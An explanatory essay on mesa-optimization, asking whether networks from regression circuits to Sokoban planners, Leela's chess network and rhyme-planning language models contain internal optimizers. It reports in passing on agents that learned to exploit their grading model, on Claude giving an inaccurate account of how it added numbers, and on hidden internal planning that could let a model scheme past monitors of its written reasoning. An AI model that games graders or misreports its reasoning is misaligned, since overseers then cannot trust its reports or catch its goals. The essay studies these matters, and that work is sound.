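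One possible test is to change the guess partway through. In the earlier example of fitting y = 2x, a step size of 0.2 halves the error each time, so the guess goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Suppose researchers add 4 to the guess after the second step, making it 5.5. An optimizer would move it back toward 2, first to 3.75 and then to 2.875. A circuit that adds the same amounts regardless of the current guess would move it to 5.75 and then 5.875. The researchers would have to change the guess everywhere the network stores it, including in the remaining errors on the examples.

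Another test is to replace the examples inside the network with ones that follow a different rule, and check whether later layers solve the new problem. The rule would have to be one the model could not have memorized, because otherwise a task vector that triggers a lookup would also pass. Researchers would also need to rule out counting and averaging as explanations, and show that blocking the mechanism makes the model worse at learning from ordinary prompts.

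None of these studies ran such tests on a large model trained on natural text. Shen and colleagues used a model of that kind but mainly compared its outputs. Prompts with invented codes or lists of number pairs would be a good start, because the model can't recall or copy the answer. Researchers could first check the tests on a network with layers like MesaNet's, which contain an optimizer by design.

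## Whether an optimizer of this kind would be an agent

Even if researchers found that a large language model reduces an internal objective as it reads a prompt, as the small networks of von Oswald and colleagues do, people would still disagree about how much that matters. This is because they disagree about what makes something an optimizer and whether an optimizer has to be an agent. Much of this argument took place in December 2022, in the comments under *Paper*, a forum post summarizing the group's regression experiments.

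### The exchange of December 2022

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, thought a reader could easily skim the post and miss its main point, which he described as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The post's author added this remark to the summary, but also placed the result alongside earlier work in which networks with fixed weights learned from rewards, and found the evidence about the mechanism more interesting.

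nostalgebraist replied that the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and that these networks have none. Some programs take any function and work out its derivative. Others compute one particular function that happens to be the derivative of another, and the regression circuit belongs with these. nostalgebraist was happy to say that the circuit does gradient descent on squared error, but not that it has a general ability to do gradient descent and applies it to squared error. Without that requirement the word "optimizer" is empty, because every program maximizes something. A program that only ever prints 7 is perfect by a measure that gives one point for printing 7.

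One can't easily retarget the circuit from squared error to another objective, such as absolute error. If a guess w predicts wx for an example (x, y), half the squared error pushes the guess by (y − wx)x. The absolute error pushes it by x if the guess is too low and by −x if it is too high. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a starting guess of 0, the pushes add up to 10 for squared error and 3 for absolute error. The attention head computes the 10 by passing the outputs 2 and 4 through a matrix. A matrix can scale a number, but it can't turn every positive number into 1, as absolute error requires, so that objective would take a different circuit.

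The post's author came to agree that "optimizer" could sensibly mean a retargetable search, but suspected that there was no clear cutoff. The author was unsure whether it would be enough if some prompts made a circuit switch among three kinds of error, or if no prompt did but changing one number inside the network would. It was also unclear how much of a circuit one can change before it becomes a different circuit. Hubinger and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

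Each prompt gives the regression circuit different examples, and so a different best rule to find, but the circuit's objective, its measure of error, stays the same. nostalgebraist thought this limited what the result could explain. If a language model has to work out from its prompt what to optimize, a circuit with one built-in objective doesn't explain how it does that.

Other participants accepted that the networks contained an optimizer but doubted that it was the worrying kind. One pointed out that an optimizer that minimizes (x² − 2)² hardly matters. The usual fears, such as a system that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, depend on an objective that accounts for the effects of the system's outputs on the world. The reply was that gradient descent, as developers use it to train networks, doesn't seek power either, and everyone calls it an optimizer. Both points seem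 right, since the word "optimizer" can apply to a system that doesn't pose this danger.

One participant then said the result answers the argument that an internal optimization algorithm would be too inefficient for training to find, but not the argument that training favors optimizers whose only objective is accuracy. The participant's reason was that the optimizers in these networks only improve their fit to the examples in the prompt. The participant also predicted that researchers would find that Decision Transformers, which learn from records of actions and rewards, contain optimizers that evaluate consequences.

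### Three tests

The exchange suggests three tests for a mechanism. The mechanism searches if it scores alternatives and uses the scores to choose or improve one. It is retargetable if replacing only its objective would make it pursue the new one. It weighs consequences if its objective depends on what its outputs would cause.

| Mechanism | Searches | Retargetable | Weighs consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
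| Induction head | no | no | no |
| One-step regression circuit | barely | no | no |
| Chess program with tree search | yes | yes | only on the board |

An induction head fails the first test because it scores earlier positions only for how well they match. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a winter 2022 research training program, says that attention could technically be called a search, but that this is an unhelpful way to think about transformers. The head also has no separate objective to swap. Editing its matching matrix would make it match on something else, but that matrix is most of the mechanism.

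The regression circuit computes which direction to move a single guess but doesn't evaluate the new guess. A deeper network that repeatedly corrected its errors would come much closer to searching. A network that computed the answer by a formula would fail the search test, although it might predict exactly as well. But either network would only be fitting numbers already in the prompt, which its outputs can't affect.

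The chess program is different because its objective is a separate part. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the program with a score of +3 or −5, and another allows replies that leave it with +4 or 0. If the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program, the moves are worth −5 and 0, and the program plays the second. If we change the objective to the lowest score, the worst replies are those that score +3 and +4, so the same search plays the first. But the program would fail the consequences test for anything off the board, because its search doesn't include whether its opponent is getting tired or whether someone is about to turn off the computer.

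In real chess engines, the goal can be harder to separate from the rest of the system. Leela Chess Zero combines a tree search with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win from each position the search reaches (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Reversing the estimates would make the engine try to lose, but the network would still suggest good moves for it to examine.

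A thermostat also passes only some of the tests. Turning the dial retargets it, but it doesn't search, and it reacts to the temperature without predicting what the heating will do. Demski argued that a controller with enough well-tuned reactions could steer toward a goal as effectively as a search. So a mechanism that fails these tests isn't a planner, but a system full of such mechanisms could still be harmful.

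### Optimization without a module

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that yes-or-no tests are a poor fit for neural networks. It compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search through variations and relies on rules of thumb, but years of slower searching have shaped those rules. According to the essay, networks probably optimize in much the same way, using a messy mix of heuristics that borrows from search algorithms without running any of them cleanly.

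The main argument against a transformer learning to search is that the search would take up too much space. A search algorithm repeats one step many times, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. To run ten steps of a search in one forward pass, it would have to store roughly the same procedure ten times, and the essay argues that training would probably find better uses for those weights. The essay also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that still played very well without its tree search, with a rating of 3055, but notes that the network might have been simulating moves internally. A commenter objected that layers can do many things at once, so each might have room for a copy of a search procedure, especially if it helped with a wide range of tasks.

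If the essay is right, GPT-2 does a little optimizing and GPT-3 does somewhat more, but there is no point at which a model becomes an optimizer. Researchers would then have time to study optimization while it is weak. But they shouldn't expect to find an optimizer module, and they may learn little about search in one network by studying it in another.

The essay also predicted that networks that learn to solve mazes, play chess or solve small optimization problems, such as the knapsack problem, would not rediscover the textbook algorithms. It predicted that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 would play chess mostly by refined heuristics and would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm can play both.

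### How the predictions have fared

The knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total value that fit within a size limit. Suppose the limit is 10, one item has size 6 and value 9, and two others each have size 5 and value 7. A common rule of thumb is to start with the item that has the most value for its size. Here that is the item worth 9, which leaves no room for either of the others. The textbook method, dynamic programming, goes through the items one at a time and records the smallest size that achieves each total value. After the first two items, a value of 9 takes size 6 and a value of 7 takes size 5. Adding the third item to the second gives a value of 14 at size 10, which is the best answer.

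A network can run this method. *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (2020) builds one by hand, with three hidden layers that carry out the update for one item. *KNARsack* (2025) describes networks that learn their weights from data, but they are trained to follow the dynamic program. Neither paper tests the prediction about whether a network would find the method without being shown the steps, and apparently nobody has. In the comments on the essay, one reader expected a network with enough layers to find dynamic programming, and one of the essay's writers said that such a result would change their view quite a bit.

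So far, the evidence from maze-solving models concerns their internal maps. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found features (directions in a network's activations that stand for something specific) that encode single connections between neighboring squares. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reviews this and related work, including research on attention heads that track which squares are adjacent. Both a search and a good set of rules of thumb would need a map like this, so the prediction is still open.

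The best example of a learned planner is a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a wrong move can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network stores a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. It sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

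*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how the network makes its plans. Some of its activations form a grid for each direction of movement, and a high value in a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends both a few squares at a time until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another path can take its place. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6% when the researchers erased the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths, and by 10.5% when they erased those in 37 other channels.

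The group concludes that agentic learned optimizers exist. It contrasts its network with von Oswald and colleagues' regression networks, which it says optimize but don't behave agentically. It also found a small mismatch of the kind Hubinger and colleagues had warned about. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the values in the network's plans don't depend on path length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

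The Sokoban network passes two of the three tests, since it compares competing paths and takes account of what its moves would do on the board. Whether it passes the third, that it can be retargeted, is less clear. It plans for wherever the targets are, but making it pursue a goal other than putting boxes on targets would probably mean rebuilding the parts that start and extend the paths.

This algorithm is much cleaner than the essay would suggest, but it doesn't quite refute the essay because the network is recurrent. It runs the same three layers three times before every move, so it doesn't have to store a separate copy of each step. According to the essay, its arguments would need rethinking for such designs.

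The chess network inside Leela is a fairer comparison because it is a 15-layer transformer without recurrence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined how it chooses moves without the engine's tree search. In difficult puzzles, its choice of first move depended unusually strongly on information stored at the square where its next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Blocking the attention that carries this information back also made the choice worse. The researchers showed that the network looks ahead, but they traced only one line of play and didn't test whether it compares several, as a search would.

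Sandmann and colleagues found that looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. They checked which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move appeared partway through but was replaced by a quieter one in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was still working, but the later layers favored safe play. When the researchers pushed the network away from that preference, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The findings fit the essay's picture well, since the network both looks ahead and has habits that can override the result.

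### Looking ahead in a language model

Training on text rewards only good next-token predictions, whereas chess and Sokoban reward long plans. Even so, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

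TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", and when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, it wrote "jaguar". The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. For example, it activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

An induction head could not have supplied "rabbit", because the word appears nowhere earlier in the text. In a narrow sense, this mechanism is more retargetable than the regression circuit. The researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to fit. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The evidence for search is weaker. Two candidate words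 were active at once, but nothing shows that the model compared the lines each would lead to. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

Planning a rhyme doesn't require an objective beyond prediction. Poets choose their rhymes in advance and write toward them, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will better predict the words leading up to it. Such a model is still only predicting text, although it may use some of the same mechanisms that a planner would.

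In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation makes it produce a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. Representing "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" isn't enough, because the model would write "is" next anyway. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to represent "accountant" in advance to choose "an" over "a".

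The version with 14 billion weights usually wrote "an" where it was correct, while those with 1.7 billion or fewer always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them fivefold helped models that had failed. But this is planning only one word ahead, and in rhyming couplets the larger models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line around it.

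Open models differ in how they rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme could be read from the activations at the line break in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The replacement made almost no difference in any other model. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it, which is closer to looking something up than to planning.

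This also shows how easy it is to overestimate planning, since in most of these models the information readable at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Even in Gemma, the experiment shows only that information about the rhyme's sound moves to the line break, not that the model has chosen a word. Ma and Rui's main tests used just five pairs of prompts.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

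A model that plans a rhyme is still planning text, so the participants in the 2022 exchange who wanted to see consequences would be more interested in in-context reinforcement learning, where the prompt contains earlier actions and the rewards they earned. The DeepMind system that played bandit problems and started the 2020 argument is an early example.

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues proposed a different way to produce the ability, as *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) recounts. They recorded ordinary reinforcement learning programs improving at their tasks and trained a transformer on these histories. Suppose a program tries two slot machines at random, finds that the second pays more, and gradually settles on it. A transformer that learns to predict the program's next choice has to predict this shift toward the machine that has paid more. The transformer can then improve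 at a new task in the same way, with its weights frozen and its own choices and rewards in the prompt.

Here, learning from the prompt does serve to increase reward, even though the training was pure prediction. *TR-ICRL* (2026) states the underlying hypothesis that a forward pass with fixed weights carries out a reinforcement learning procedure. Improved choices alone don't establish this, because a network could have learned the rule "repeat whatever has brought the best reward", which uses the rewards without predicting what an action would lead to.

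Induction heads can contribute to this kind of learning by finding an earlier moment that resembles the present one. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* builds this matching directly into a transformer so that the model doesn't have to learn it, which is meant to make training more stable and reduce the data needed. The length of the match made little difference. Versions that matched up to one, two or three items scored 0.74, 0.71 and 0.76, and the differences were about as large as the uncertainty. A copying circuit can therefore be a useful part of a system that pursues reward, but only as its memory, because the head would retrieve the same earlier moment even if that moment had brought a penalty instead of a reward.

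General-purpose language models seem to make much less use of reward. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, giving them records of earlier attempts and their rewards. The models improved as the records grew, but they improved almost as much when the researchers flipped the rewards, randomized them or left them out. This held even when the models were told to explore or to reason about the rewards. Shuffled and corrupted attempts worked as well as real ones.

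Flipping the rewards tests whether a model can be retargeted, and these models failed the test. A learner that pursued the reward in its prompt would have started doing the opposite of what had worked before. The experiment is good evidence that improving over repeated attempts doesn't by itself mean a model is optimizing for reward. But it covers only models that read raw records of attempts, not models like Laskin and colleagues' transformer, whose training was meant to produce the ability to optimize for reward.

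### One forward pass and a whole system

All of these mechanisms work inside a network, and most of the dispute over GPT-3 concerned what could happen in one forward pass. Many systems in 2026 run a model thousands of times on one task, and the model writes out its reasoning, calls tools and reads the results. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* anticipated this when it ranked systems by how well they could plan long-term. A model with a long context that thinks step by step was at the low end, and a model that can write plans to a scratchpad or database and use them later ranked higher. The top system simulates large parts of the world and searches for the actions with the best results.

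A system that works this way can pass all three tests in ways we can observe. It can write down several ways to fix a bug, try each one and keep the one that works. Someone can retarget it by changing a sentence in its instructions. It also reads about the effects of its actions before it acts again. None of this requires a search inside any single forward pass, since each pass may only be predicting a sensible next step.

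Training has changed too. When a model learns only from existing text, the effects of its predictions can't change its loss. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes agents that take notes so they can continue a task after their context fills up. The reward depends on the outcome of the whole attempt and is credited to every token the agent wrote, including notes from much earlier, so training favors notes that help later in the task. In early experiments, the agents often learned to exploit the model that graded their answers, and the researchers had to add checks for hedging and excessive length.

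*Context Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn strategies for editing their own context. The paper warns that rewarding a model simply for making edits could teach it to make unnecessary ones that discard important information. In one setup, a model can also revise its own written instructions to get a better score, a form of optimization that happens entirely in text.

The two levels aren't completely separate, because written reasoning can leave out or misdescribe what happens in a forward pass. The Anthropic researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its output described carrying the one. Hanna and Ameisen point out that planning inside the network could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning.

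Copying circuits are relevant only to the question about a single forward pass. An agent's induction heads may copy a file name from its notes or the next item from a plan it wrote an hour earlier. They would still fail all three tests, as they do in a two-layer model, whether or not the agent as a whole was pursuing a goal.
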